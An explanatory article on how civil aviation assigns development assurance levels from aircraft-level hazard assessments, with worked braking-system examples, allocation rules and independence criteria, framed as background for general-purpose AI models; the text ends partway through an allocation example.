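# How aviation sets development assurance levels from aircraft hazards, and what this means for general-purpose AI models

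## What is a development assurance level?

A development assurance level (DAL) is a grade from A to E that sets how much care engineers must take, and prove they have taken, when developing part of a civil aircraft. It governs how they write and check requirements, review designs, test the result and keep records. Level A is the strictest and applies where a mistake could destroy the aircraft. Level E applies where a mistake could not affect safety, so the developer has to give the regulator little more than a justification for choosing it.

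Engineers work out the development assurance level from the whole aircraft, not from the software or circuit itself. They ask what would happen to the aircraft and the people on board if one of the aircraft's functions went wrong, then use the answer to set the level for the equipment involved. A program therefore has no required level until its developers know what aircraft function it will serve. By contrast, companies finish and release general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task inside many different products, before most of those uses exist.

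### Functions, systems and items

Development assurance terms have stricter meanings than they do in everyday English. Most of the definitions come from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), in which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advises manufacturers on how to show that an aircraft's systems are safe enough to certify. That document does not define "function" or "item", so those definitions come from *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024), a European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) memorandum that borrows the wording of an industry standard.

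A function is the "intended behavior" of an aircraft, or of some part of it, "regardless of implementation". For example, slowing down on the ground is a function. Wheel brakes, thrust reversers and spoilers (wing panels that rise to reduce lift) all perform it, and the function stays the same if a designer changes the mix. A system is a defined combination of parts that performs one or more functions, such as the braking system. A system contains equipment, the boxes that a mechanic can install and remove, and equipment contains items. An item is a bounded set of either hardware elements or software elements that analysts treat as one thing. In a brake control unit, the program is one item and the circuit board that runs it is another. Analysts assign assurance levels to items but not to anything smaller, such as a single line of code.

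A failure is an occurrence after which a component no longer works as intended. This includes both loss of function (brakes that do not come on) and malfunction (brakes that come on during take-off). An error is a mistake made by a person, such as a pilot or mechanic who skips a step or takes a wrong one. An engineer's mistake in requirements, design or implementation is a development error. The FAA adds that errors may cause failures but are not failures themselves.

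A failure condition is a situation, caused wholly or partly by failures or errors, that affects the aircraft or people. Engineers consider the phase of flight, the weather and outside events when they assess it. For example, losing the brakes while parked at a gate matters far less than losing them just after touchdown on a short, wet runway.

### Why mistakes need different treatment from breakdowns

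Engineers can measure how often parts wear, crack and overheat, so probability is well suited to describing these failures. For a failure condition that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, the FAA looks for an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would log 90 million hours. At one in a billion per hour, the expected number of such events over the life of the whole fleet is 0.09.

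Designers reach figures like this largely through duplication. If each of two independent channels has a one in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is one in ten billion. The FAA also requires designers to assume that any single element can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and to show that the result would not be catastrophic.

The arithmetic does not work for development errors. Software does not wear out, but a mistake in a program is present in every copy from the first flight and takes effect whenever the right combination of inputs occurs. Two channels that run the same program contain the same mistake and can fail together, so engineers cannot multiply their failure probabilities as if the failures were independent. Engineers also cannot look up how often unknown mistakes will cause failures, because they correct the mistakes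 they know about. Observing the rate in flight would take too long at the safety levels in question, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

In response to comments on a 2016 rule proposal, EASA said that an applicant must address both random failures and development errors. For development errors, it said, the probability target "is translated into a level of confidence in the development assurance process".

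According to the FAA, engineers traditionally looked for development errors using exhaustive tests, direct inspection and other methods that could completely characterise how a system performs. It says these methods may still be enough for a simple system with few functions and few connections to other systems. A controller with ten on/off inputs has 1,024 input combinations, and a technician can try them all. With sixty inputs there are more than a billion billion combinations, and a rig that tested a million every second would need about 36,500 years. Real systems are even harder to test exhaustively, because their behaviour also depends on earlier events and on the state of the systems they exchange data with. The FAA says exhaustive testing fails for integrated or complex systems either because engineers cannot determine all the states of the system or of those connected to it, or because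 there are too many tests to run.

The FAA defines development assurance as all the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that errors in requirements, design and implementation have been found and corrected. Much of the work consists of validation (establishing that the requirements are correct and complete) and verification (establishing that the finished system meets them). Engineers keep the two separate because a braking system can pass every test against its requirements and still be dangerous if a requirement was wrong. A further activity, process assurance, checks that the team is following its own plans.

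This work gives grounds for confidence, but it doesn't measure how many errors remain. More of it should give better grounds, though whether it does is an empirical question. Because the work is expensive, the FAA scales it using levels A to E. The rigour "should be determined by the severity of potential effects on the airplane".

EASA does not ask for development assurance on hydro-mechanical systems that engineers can fully verify by other means. It generally does not ask for it on sailplanes or light sport aeroplanes either, but it wants early discussion if one of these aircraft has an unfamiliar kind of critical system.

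### The rule and the standards behind it

For large aeroplanes, the US federal regulation 14 CFR 25.1309 requires that any catastrophic failure condition be extremely improbable and not result from a single failure. It sets looser limits for milder conditions. The FAA amended the rule in August 2024 to standardise how applicants assess the safety of systems, including flight controls and engines (NIST, *System Safety Assessments*, 2024). The rule sets required outcomes but contains no scale from A to E. Industry committees write the detailed method in documents, which regulators then recognise as one acceptable way to comply.

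The method developed in stages. The FAA first assigned numerical probabilities to system failures in 1982. By 1998, an advisory group was warning the agency that techniques designed for conventional systems might not cover highly integrated systems built on electronics and software. European regulators added development assurance to their requirements for large aeroplanes in 2003.

SAE International, an engineering society that publishes standards, formed its S-18 committee in 1992 on the FAA's recommendation. Eric Peterson, an FAA safety engineer and the committee's vice chair, told Aerospace America that manufacturers had all been using different techniques, which made it hard to check that every aircraft met the same safety objectives. In late 1996 the committee published ARP4754, which people in the field call the "what to do" book, and ARP4761, which they call the "how to do it" book.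 Two further standards, from the US body RTCA, apply once the work reaches individual items. All four have equivalents from the European standards organisation EUROCAE.

| Standard | European twin | Subject | Editions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARP4754 | ED-79 | Development of aircraft and systems | 1996; A, 2010; B, 2023 |
| ARP4761 | ED-135 | Safety assessment | 1996; A, 2023 |
| DO-178 | ED-12 | Software | C, 2011 (current) |
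| DO-254 | ED-80 | Electronic hardware | 2000 |

The 2010 edition, ARP4754A, introduced the distinction between a function development assurance level (FDAL) and an item development assurance level (IDAL). An FDAL governs the work of defining what a function must do, and an IDAL governs the building of the hardware or software that performs it. The FAA's *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011) recognised ARP4754A and told applicants to propose both sets of levels, with reasons, in a certification plan that the FAA must agree to.

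On 20 December 2023, SAE International published *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (ARP4754B) and *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (ARP4761A), and moved the detailed rules for assigning levels from the first document to the second. ARP4754B now refers readers to ARP4761A for safety assessment. ARP4761A is 692 pages long, about twice the length of the 1996 edition.

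In late 2026, EASA and the FAA recognise different editions. EASA recognises ED-79B, the counterpart of ARP4754B, and accepts older editions for existing products. The FAA still formally recognises ARP4754A. It listed its 2011 circular as active in February 2026, and its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Advisory Circulars (ACs) Open for Comment* contained three drafts in late November, none of which would replace that circular. The FAA's position is slightly inconsistent, because in its 2024 circular on system safety it asks readers to use the latest version of the industry documents but refers them to the 2011 circular for guidance on development assurance.

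The A and B editions differ little in practice. EASA lists only two differences that a company should consider at levels A, B and C: a clearer definition of a "derived" requirement (one that adds behaviour beyond what the higher-level requirements ask for) and better guidance on managing changes. A company still working from the 1996 text has more to change, including adding independent checking at the top two levels and strict control over changes to design data. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *New Publication* (2026) announced a notice clarifying passages that readers might misinterpret in ED-79B, the newest edition.

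### What a level demands in practice

Software offers the most concrete example of what a level requires. According to Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit*, compliance with DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the software standard DO-178, had been the main way to get commercial aircraft software approved for about two decades when its successor arrived. The original DO-178 classified software as critical, essential or non-essential, the first revision used levels 1 to 3, and DO-178B introduced the letters.

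DO-178C is a list of objectives. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the FAA tells developers who choose to follow DO-178C to satisfy every objective for their assigned level and to produce records that demonstrate it. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) gives the number of objectives for each level and the "structural coverage" required, meaning how thoroughly tests must exercise the code.

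| Level | Worst effect of a software fault | Objectives | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | No safety effect | None | None |

The individual objectives are simple. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) lists seven for a program's high-level requirements, including that they be accurate, consistent, verifiable and traceable to system requirements. Most of the effort goes into producing evidence that each objective has been met. Before development starts, the team writes separate plans for certification, development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance.

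The team can choose how it works to meet the objectives. Umer compared two similar aerospace projects, one run in traditional sequential stages and the other in the short repeated cycles of the Scrum method, and reports that the Scrum project met the level A objectives. To do so, it needed independent testers and certification specialists built into the process.

The largest increase in the number of objectives is from level D to level C, which adds 36. At level D, a team tests the software against its requirements but does not have to measure how much of the code those tests execute. The FAA does not include the source code or the design description in the approved design data for level D software.

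Higher up, the count moves little and the content of the objectives changes more. Take an invented line from a braking program: raise the wing panels if the aircraft's weight is on its wheels and either the left or the right wheels are spinning. Three conditions feed this one decision, which gives eight possible combinations. Four tests are enough for level A:

| Test | Weight on wheels | Left spinning | Right spinning | Raise panels? |
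|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Level C requires statement coverage, which test 1 alone achieves because it makes the program carry out the instruction to raise the panels. Level B requires decision coverage, meaning that the tests must produce both a "yes" and a "no", and test 2 produces the "no". Level A also requires testers to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which is called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Tests 1 and 2 show this for the weight on the wheels, tests 1 and 3 for the left wheels, and tests 3 and 4 for the right wheels, because each pair differs only in that condition. If the programmer had accidentally reversed the check on the right wheels, the program would still pass tests 1 and 2, which are enough for level B. Test 3 would expose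 the mistake, because the panels would rise with no wheels spinning.

The level also determines who must verify the work. *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (2024) explains that level A requires MC/DC "with independence" and level B requires decision coverage with independence. In practice, someone other than the developer has to verify the work, since people tend to miss their own misunderstandings. For statement coverage, *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) lists independent verification at levels A and B, the same objective without independence at C, and no such objective at D. EASA also considers independent validation and verification of whole systems necessary at levels A and B. The difference between levels A and B is therefore larger than their 71 and 69 objectives suggest, because an objective that appears at both levels can require a different amount of work at each.

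## How does a hazard assessment classify the failure of an aircraft function?

A functional hazard assessment (FHA) is, in practice, a long table. Each row lists one way an aircraft function could go wrong, the effects and their severity. The FAA expects manufacturers to prepare the FHA before they start detailed safety analysis, revise it as the design develops, and use it to determine function development assurance levels. Engineers can often calculate how likely a failure condition is, but identifying and classifying one depends on experienced people. The FAA calls this work "necessarily qualitative". *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a tool that drafts hazard scenarios with a language model but still leaves severity classification to qualified analysts.

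### From functions to failure conditions

The assessment starts with a list of the aircraft's functions. The usual teaching example is the S18, an imaginary airliner that SAE International uses to demonstrate its standards. Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues describe it in *Contract-based design and safety analysis of an aircraft wheel brake system* (2015) as a twin-engined aircraft that carries 300 to 350 passengers on flights of about five hours. It has nine basic functions, including control on the ground. Engineers break that function into narrower ones until they reach the four functions of the wheel brakes: slowing the aircraft, steering it by braking harder on one side, stopping the wheels from spinning as they retract, and holding the parked aircraft still.

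Real lists are longer. *Research on Functional Hazard Assessment Technology of Military Aircraft*, by Li and An, lists 15 top-level and 71 second-level functions for one military aircraft. A gap in the list affects every later step, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Functional Safety Analysis* warns that analysts may miss hazards if they leave out minor or non-obvious functions.

For each function, engineers then list the ways it can fail. It may stop altogether, work only partly, produce the wrong result, operate without being commanded, or act too early or too late. They also separate failures that trigger a warning to the crew from those that do not. This requires little knowledge of what is inside the equipment. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear (a sudden change in wind speed or direction). Its software may be complex, but its potential failures can be reduced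 to false alerts, misleading information and no prediction.

Assessors next look at when the failure happens. Li and An divide a flight into ten phases, from standing still to braking after landing. They consider landing gear that drops without a command, for example, to be a safety problem only in cruise. There it adds drag, and the airflow may tear off a gear door and throw it against the airframe. They class this failure as major.

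Engineers also consider other failures and bad weather that might occur at the same time. According to the FAA, failure conditions that are minor or major individually can be hazardous or catastrophic together. The S18 example therefore has a separate requirement that covers losing the brakes on one side along with the rudder or nose-wheel steering, since the pilots would need the steering to correct the pull from the remaining brakes.

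Engineers carry out this process at two levels. In the aircraft-level FHA, they assess functions such as slowing down on the ground, and these failure conditions do not depend on which equipment the designers choose. In the system-level FHA, they assess what one system contributes, such as wheel braking, so they need to know how the designers have divided the functions among systems. SAE cites the wheel brake system FHA as an example of a document that manufacturers submit to regulators.

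An FHA covers only the failures that its analysts thought of. Leong, Kelly and Alexander (2017), in *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems*, argue that existing hazard analysis methods tend to ignore such unknowns. Researchers at MIT repeated the wheel brake analysis using STPA, a method developed there that looks for unsafe control actions as well as failures. They report finding hazards that the standard process had omitted, especially ones involving software, human factors and operations, in the conclusion quoted in *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*. They were testing their own university's method, but the result is a reason not to treat a completed FHA as exhaustive.

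### Severity classes and their limits

Engineers describe the effects of a failure condition on the aircraft, its crew, its passengers and anyone nearby, then assign a severity class based on the worst effect. Each class has a limit on how often the failure condition may occur per flight hour, on average, and a matching development assurance level.

| Class | Aircraft | Passengers and others | Flight crew | Limit per flight hour | Level |
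|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Usually destroyed | Two or more deaths | Death or incapacitation | 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin or capability | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | Too overloaded or distressed to perform tasks reliably | 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) | B |
| Major | Significant loss | Physical distress, possibly injuries | Significantly more work, or discomfort | 10⁻⁵ (one in 100,000) | C |
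| Minor | Slight loss | Discomfort | Slightly more work | 10⁻³ (one in 1,000) | D |
| No safety effect | None | Inconvenience | None | None | E |

The level in the last column applies to the top-level function, before engineers divide the work among systems and items. A function takes the level that matches its worst failure condition, whether or not regulations require the equipment. The FAA points out that a required transponder may have only minor failure conditions, while an optional autopilot may have catastrophic ones.

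Each limit is "on the order of" the figure shown, because data on component failures are imprecise. The FAA may accept a calculated result up to twice the limit for a major failure condition and up to three times for a hazardous or catastrophic one. It does not require manufacturers to calculate a probability for minor failure conditions.

The one-in-a-billion figure dates from the development of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that 10% of them resulted from the design of aircraft systems. They concluded that these system-related accidents should happen less than once in ten million flight hours. Adding up the probabilities of every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, which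 is 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed under this approach have been acceptably safe in service, but it says the figure is not a target for accident rates.

The limit on a failure's probability also depends on how engineers average it over time. Leveson, in *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements*, quotes a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight for all the wheels braking without a command late in the take-off run, which equals 10⁻⁹ per hour over the S18's five-hour flight. The FAA's 2024 guidance does not allow this averaging when a failure matters only in one phase of flight. Engineers must divide the probability per flight by one hour, however long the flight lasts, so the limit for the same failure becomes 10⁻⁹ per flight, five times stricter.

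The rule that no single failure may be catastrophic applies however low the calculated probability of that failure. The FAA treats any group of failures as a single failure unless engineers can show that they are independent, so losing two brake channels that depend on the same power supply may count as a single failure. The FAA makes an exception for failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree would not happen, but manufacturers may not use probability calculations to argue for this exception.

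### A worked example: slowing down on the ground

The first four rows of the table below come from the UK Ministry of Defence, which adapted them from the example in ARP4761. The last two come from the S18 safety requirements that Bozzano and colleagues list. V1 is the speed during take-off above which pilots should no longer try to stop, because they may not have enough runway left.

| Failure condition | Phase | Reason for the class | Class |
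|---|---|---|---|
| All deceleration lost, no warning | Landing or rejected take-off | The aircraft runs off the end of the runway at high speed | Catastrophic |
| All deceleration lost, crew warned | Landing | The crew choose a more suitable airport, alert emergency services and prepare passengers for an overrun | Hazardous |
| All deceleration lost, no warning | Taxi | The aircraft hits a terminal, vehicle or other aircraft at low speed | Major |
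| All deceleration lost, crew warned | Taxi | The crew steer clear of obstacles | No safety effect |
| All wheels brake without a command | Take-off, after V1 | The aircraft may be unable either to take off or to stop on the runway | Catastrophic |
| All wheels lock without a command | Take-off, before V1 | The aircraft should still have room to stop, but the crew may struggle to control it | Hazardous |

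The worst class is catastrophic, so the function needs level A.

The Ministry of Defence labels all four of its failure conditions in this table "unannunciated", meaning the crew get no warning. This appears to be a mistake in the second and fourth rows, because pilots would not divert to another airport over a failure they did not know about. The S18 requirements give probability limits instead of classes, so the last two classes in the table were chosen to match those limits, and the reasons beside them are inferences from the meaning of V1.

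The sources do not always agree on a failure's class. The S18 requirements classify the loss of all wheel braking during landing or a rejected take-off as hazardous, with or without a warning, whereas the Ministry of Defence classifies the loss of all deceleration without a warning as catastrophic. This is probably because an aircraft without wheel brakes can still use its thrust reversers and spoilers to slow down.

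Li and An class uncommanded deceleration after V1 as hazardous, one class below its classification in the S18 example. This disagreement is harder to explain, because both assessments expect the aircraft to leave the runway at high speed. Li and An predict serious damage and possible injury to the crew, but not deaths. They were also assessing a military aircraft under a different standard, which allows catastrophic failure conditions up to ten times as often as the civil limit does.

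### What engineers may assume about the crew

The first two rows of the braking table describe the same loss of capability in the same phase of flight. The second is classified as hazardous rather than catastrophic because the crew know about the failure and respond well.

The FAA lets manufacturers rely on such a response only if they verify that the aircraft provides the warning in every relevant situation, that the crew will recognise it, and that the crew can reasonably be expected to complete the necessary action in time. They consult pilots, engineers and human factors specialists to verify this, and in complex cases they may need to confirm the result in a simulator or test aircraft. The action must not require exceptional skill or strength, or interfere with other safety tasks.

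If the crew can recognise the failure and the response does not overload them, engineers may assume they will respond correctly. Engineers do not include a probability of pilot error, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify. A response that nearly every crew would get right can therefore receive the same credit as one that most crews would get right. Such an assumption about pilots proved wrong on the Boeing 737 MAX.

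The FAA limits this credit for crew action. Engineers must also consider what happens if the crew respond late or not at all, and they must change the task or the system if the crew cannot complete the action satisfactorily. Manufacturers may not use crew action as a substitute for good system design.

If a safety case relies on the crew to respond to a failure, it must also cover the warning that alerts them. The FAA treats the loss of a warning as a separate failure condition, which is major unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. If a failure would be catastrophic without a warning, the combination of that failure and a failed warning must occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Suppose an aircraft loses all ability to decelerate once in ten million flight hours, which is the limit for a hazardous failure condition. If the warning fails independently, it can be missing in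 at most one in 100 of those cases, since 10⁻⁷ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁹.

### Why the class belongs to the whole aircraft

A failure's class also depends on the aircraft's surroundings, and regulators have disagreed about how to account for them. When a failure sends an aircraft off the runway, the outcome depends heavily on what the aircraft hits, but manufacturers cannot analyse every airport. The FAA's policy was to treat an uncontrolled departure from the runway as catastrophic at about 30 knots or more and hazardous below that, unless the manufacturer could justify another class. EASA used a different scale based on speed, and the differences between the two approaches contributed to design changes on some aircraft.

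The authorities of the United States, the European Union, Canada and Brazil agreed on a common practice in CATA's *Runway Excursion Hazard Classification* (2024), about seven years after the issue was first raised. For an aircraft leaving the runway, the minimum class is catastrophic above 60 knots, hazardous above 30 and up to 60, and major at 30 or below. A failure that sends an aircraft off the runway at 45 knots can therefore be classified as hazardous, where the earlier FAA policy would normally have made it catastrophic. For the same aircraft, the permitted probability of that failure is then 100 times higher, the development assurance level is B instead of A, and the ban on single failures no longer applies.

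Speed is only one input, and engineers must choose a higher class if other effects warrant it. Under CATA's standard conditions, engineers normally assume a dry runway at an elevation of 5,000 feet and a crosswind of at least 10 knots, and they may ignore buildings and vehicles beyond the runway. If a failure becomes catastrophic only in stronger winds, they may need to find the wind speed at which this happens and combine the probability of such winds with that of the failure.

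Other equipment on the aircraft can also change the class. In Li and An's aircraft-level FHA, losing all ability to decelerate on the ground is catastrophic. In their system-level FHA, losing all the wheel brakes is only hazardous, because the aircraft also has a braking parachute. The crew can reduce their landing speed by dumping fuel and dropping bombs, then release the parachute once they are below 230 km/h. Li and An expect the aircraft to leave the runway at low speed, with minor injuries.

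Without the parachute, losing the wheel brakes on that aircraft would mean losing all deceleration, and the class would rise to catastrophic, even if the brakes and their software were identical. A brake supplier can test how often and in what ways its product fails, but it cannot determine the severity class until it knows what else can stop the aircraft and what the crew will be able to do.

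## How is the level passed down from functions to hardware and software?

A hazard assessment gives a level to a whole aircraft function, such as slowing down on the ground. Several systems usually share that function, and each system contains many items, so engineers must work out what level each program and circuit needs. Giving everything the function's level would be simple but very expensive, so they check which parts back each other up. If a mistake in one program can cause a disaster only when an unrelated program is also wrong, at least one of the two can have a lower level.

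Engineers assign these levels before the design is final. In the preliminary aircraft safety assessment (PASA), they check a proposed division of functions among systems against the aircraft-level FHA and assign each function an FDAL. In a preliminary system safety assessment (PSSA), they do the same within one system and assign IDALs to its items.

The current rules first appeared in the 2010 edition of ARP4754. Steve Beland of Boeing had presented a draft to an FAA conference on behalf of a subcommittee in *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (2008). The subcommittee was unhappy with how companies applied the 1996 edition, because engineers had not always based their initial levels on rigorous safety analysis and had often wrongly linked levels to probabilities.

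### Finding the combinations that cause a failure condition

Engineers usually start with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure condition back to its possible causes. They put the failure condition at the top and the events that could cause it underneath, joined by gates. An OR gate means any one of the events is enough, while an AND gate means all of them must happen. They then break each event into its own causes until they reach events that need no further breakdown.

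Engineers extract the minimal cut sets from the finished tree. A minimal cut set is a group of events that together cause the failure condition, but would not cause it if any one of them were removed. A functional failure set applies the same idea to development assurance. Beland defines it as a single member, or a specific group of members, whose random failure or systematic error leads to the failure condition. A member can be a function, part of a function or an item, and the members of one set can belong to different systems.

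*Software Safety* (Gozay Gurbuz, 2017) gives a simplified braking example in which an aircraft has only wheel brakes and thrust reversers. The aircraft loses all deceleration on landing only if it loses both, so the fault tree has an AND gate and one functional failure set with two members. Either system can cause uncommanded deceleration after V1 if it misbehaves, so the tree for that hazard has an OR gate and two sets with one member each. Both misbehaving at once would also slow the aircraft, but that pair is not a functional failure set because either system is enough.

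Engineers can use different fault trees for assigning levels and for calculating probabilities. Specialists from the aviation authorities of Brazil, Canada, the European Union and the United States met between 2022 and 2025 to agree on how to treat mistakes that affect several parts at once. Their report, the Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*, contains an "error fault tree" for an imaginary flap system. The system has a command lane, which moves the flaps, and a monitor lane, which checks the command lane. The failure condition is losing the flaps without a warning, which is catastrophic.

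One functional failure set combines a mistake in the flap motor requirements with a mistake in the cockpit alert requirements. Another combines a software mistake in the command lane with one in the monitor lane. The tree contains no probabilities, and the authorities want engineers to treat development errors only qualitatively.

### The assignment rules

Beland's flowchart sets out the procedure as a loop:

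1. Take the function's level from the FHA.
2. Choose one failure condition and list its functional failure sets.
3. For each set, decide whether the functions in it are independent. If they are not, give all of them the full level for that failure condition. If they are, use Option 1 or Option 2 below.
4. Decide whether the items are independent, and assign their levels in the same way.
5. Repeat for every failure condition, then check that the final level of each function and item satisfies all of them.

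| Class of failure condition | One member, or members that are not independent | Option 1 for independent members | Option 2 for independent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | One at A, others at C or higher | Two at B, others at C or higher |
| Hazardous | B | One at B, others at D or higher | Two at C, others at D or higher |
| Major | C | One at C, others according to their own effects | Two at D, others according to their own effects |
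| Minor | D | One at D, others according to their own effects | Same as Option 1 |
| No safety effect | E | E | E |

The levels in the table are minimums. A member needs a higher level if a mistake in that member alone could have effects serious enough to require one.

Gozay Gurbuz, who sits on the committee responsible for the standard, reproduces the table as published in 2010. It matches Beland's draft except in two places. The draft had a separate Option 2 for minor failure conditions, which gave every member the level its own effects required, so all of them could have been at E. In the published table, at least one must be at D. The draft's heading for the single-member column also included members that are not independent. The published heading leaves them out, but this makes no practical difference because a separate part of the 2010 text covers them.

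In the braking example, the two failure conditions produce different levels:

| Failure condition | Wheel brakes | Thrust reversers |
|---|---|---|
| All deceleration lost on landing | A, or B under Option 2 | C, or B under Option 2 |
| Uncommanded deceleration after V1 | A | A |
| Level that satisfies both | A | A |

Thrust reversers that deploy by themselves late in the take-off run are catastrophic even if the brakes work. Engineers therefore cannot develop the reversers at C, as they could if they considered only the loss of deceleration. The backup that the reversers and brakes give each other on landing does not lower the level of either system.

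Parts of the wheel brake system can still be assigned a lower level than the system as a whole. Gozay Gurbuz puts the brake control unit at level A because uncommanded braking is catastrophic, but gives level B to each of two independent programs inside it, one that commands the brakes and one that monitors the commands. Option 2 applies here because a wrong command does harm only if the monitor misses it.

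Engineers could instead use Option 1, with the command program at A and the monitor at C, unless a failure of the monitor alone could have effects that require a higher level than C. Suppose a false alarm from the monitor would shut off all the wheel brakes, which the S18 requirements class as hazardous. The monitor would then be the only member of a functional failure set for a hazardous failure condition, so it would need level B. Engineers could choose A and B, or B and B, but not A and C.

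### The rules as arithmetic

Sorokos (2017), in *Generation of Model-Based Safety Arguments from Automatically Allocated Safety Integrity Levels*, rewrites the options using numbers, with A as 4, B as 3, C as 2, D as 1 and E as 0. For a functional failure set that needs level *k*:

- Option 1: one member has a level of at least *k*, and every other member has at least *k* − 2.
- Option 2: two members have at least *k* − 1, and every other member has at least *k* − 2.

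Any result below 0 counts as 0. For a catastrophic failure condition, *k* is 4, so the members get either 4 and 2 (levels A and C) or 3 and 3 (both level B). The formula does not work for minor failure conditions, because Option 2 would put both members at 0 (level E). The 2008 draft allowed this, but the published table does not.

Sorokos applies the formula to a system that needs level B and has four items, here called P, Q, R and S. The system fails if R fails, if S fails, or if P and Q both fail. R and S can each cause the failure alone, so both need B. P and Q can be at B and D, D and B, or C and C, which gives three valid allocations. Sorokos describes the third one differently, with R at A and S at C, but this is probably a slip, because S cannot be below B.

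When an item belongs to several functional failure sets, the level chosen for it in one set limits the choices in the others. *Automating Allocation of Development Assurance Levels*, by Sorokos, Papadopoulos and colleagues, describes four parts whose functional failure sets all need level A: part 1 alone; parts 1 and 2; parts 2 and 3; and parts 2, 3 and 4. Part 1 must be at A, and part 4 can be at C in every case. Putting part 2 at C forces part 3 up to A, but part 3 can drop to C if part 2 is at A, and both can also be at B. A company can choose the cheapest allocation, and Sorokos and colleagues wrote software to search for it.

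The standard's wording leaves some room for interpretation. *DALculus*, by Bieber, Delmas and Seguin, also turns the rules into a formal theory and a tool. According to Sorokos, their version requires at least three mutually independent items in any set that leads to a catastrophic failure condition. Sorokos could not see how they derived this from the standard, and the published table allows sets of two.

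A committee chose the options by judgement rather than calculating them from data on how often mistakes occur at each level. Beland described the January 2008 text as a "delicate consensus" and expected the new rules to give software and hardware about the same levels as the 1996 edition had.

Some of the notes that accompanied the draft table help engineers choose between valid allocations. If one member of a set is available much more often than another, it should generally have the higher level, which makes sense because the aircraft will sometimes depend on that member alone. According to the notes, some classes of small aircraft may also use lower levels than the table gives. In its 2011 circular, the FAA gives priority to levels set in its other circulars if there is a conflict, and it does not let manufacturers use ARP4754A to go below the levels specified for small aeroplanes.

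### When a single mistake could be catastrophic

The table allows a catastrophic failure condition to depend on a single member at level A. This is consistent with the ban on catastrophic single failures, because the ban concerns broken parts and the table concerns mistakes in development. For example, two brake channels with separate circuits can survive any single broken part, but if both run the same program, they share every mistake in it.

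Regulators have been reluctant to rely on level A alone in such cases. According to Beland's notes, the authorities may ask the company to show that its development work is rigorous enough. The Certification Management Team goes further and distinguishes "error minimization" (work that makes mistakes less likely) from "error tolerance" (design features that limit the harm when a mistake gets through). Development assurance provides error minimization, but the authorities expect both.

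The authorities accept that full tolerance may be impractical. For example, it is hard to write two truly different specifications for the control laws that turn a pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces. A company can instead add a monitor that checks how the aircraft or system behaves. Where no useful protection is feasible, the company must identify the remaining exposure and justify it. The authorities set no pass mark and call the assessment "inherently subjective".

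### What counts as independence

Engineers can use Options 1 and 2 only if they can show that the members of a set are independent. The standards recognise two kinds of independence for this purpose.

Functional independence protects against mistakes in requirements. The Certification Management Team, following ARP4754B, defines it as using different functions to make shared development errors less likely. The functions must differ sufficiently in their intended behaviour. Writing the same requirement as both text and a diagram does not count, because any mistake in it would appear in both versions. The authorities admit that it is difficult to say how different two functions must be, but they favour a backup that is simpler than the main function, uses fewer sensors or processes its signals in another way.

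Item development independence protects against mistakes made while building the hardware or software, including those that come from a programming language or a design tool. For instance, two teams might write separate programs in different languages. The protection depends on what the programs still share. Different compilers (the tools that translate source code into instructions for a processor) protect against a faulty compiler, but not a mistake in source code that both programs use. Separate source code protects against coding mistakes, but not a mistake in the requirements they share.

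ARP4761A describes two other kinds of independence, neither of which lowers an assurance level. Physical independence, such as putting two computers in different parts of the aircraft, protects against fire or a burst tyre. Process independence, such as having someone else check the work, makes mistakes less likely but does not contain those that remain.

A set of members can have either kind of independence without the other. For a catastrophic failure condition, the four combinations give these levels:

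| Functional independence | Item independence | FDALs | IDALs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | A | A |
| No | Yes | A | A and C, or B and B |
| Yes | No | A and C, or B and B | A for shared items |
| Yes | Yes | A and C, or B and B | A and C, or B and B, after a further check |

If two brake channels run the same program from the same requirements, they have neither kind of independence. Duplicating the channels helps if a part breaks, but it does not lower any level.

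If two teams write different programs from one set of braking requirements, only the items are independent. A mistake in the requirements would reach both programs, so the requirements are still developed to level A, while each program can be developed to level B.

If instead the brakes and thrust reversers have different requirements but run on the same model of computer with the same operating software, engineers can lower the FDALs, but the computer and operating software need level A. If both functions share one machine, engineers also have to check that its partitioning, the barrier between programs, keeps them apart. If it does not, they must reconsider the FDALs too.

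Having both kinds of independence gives engineers the most freedom, and also a way to go wrong. Consider only the loss of all deceleration on landing, and suppose that engineers choose these levels:

| System | Requirements (FDAL) | Software (IDAL) |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel brakes | A | C |
| Thrust reversers | C | A |
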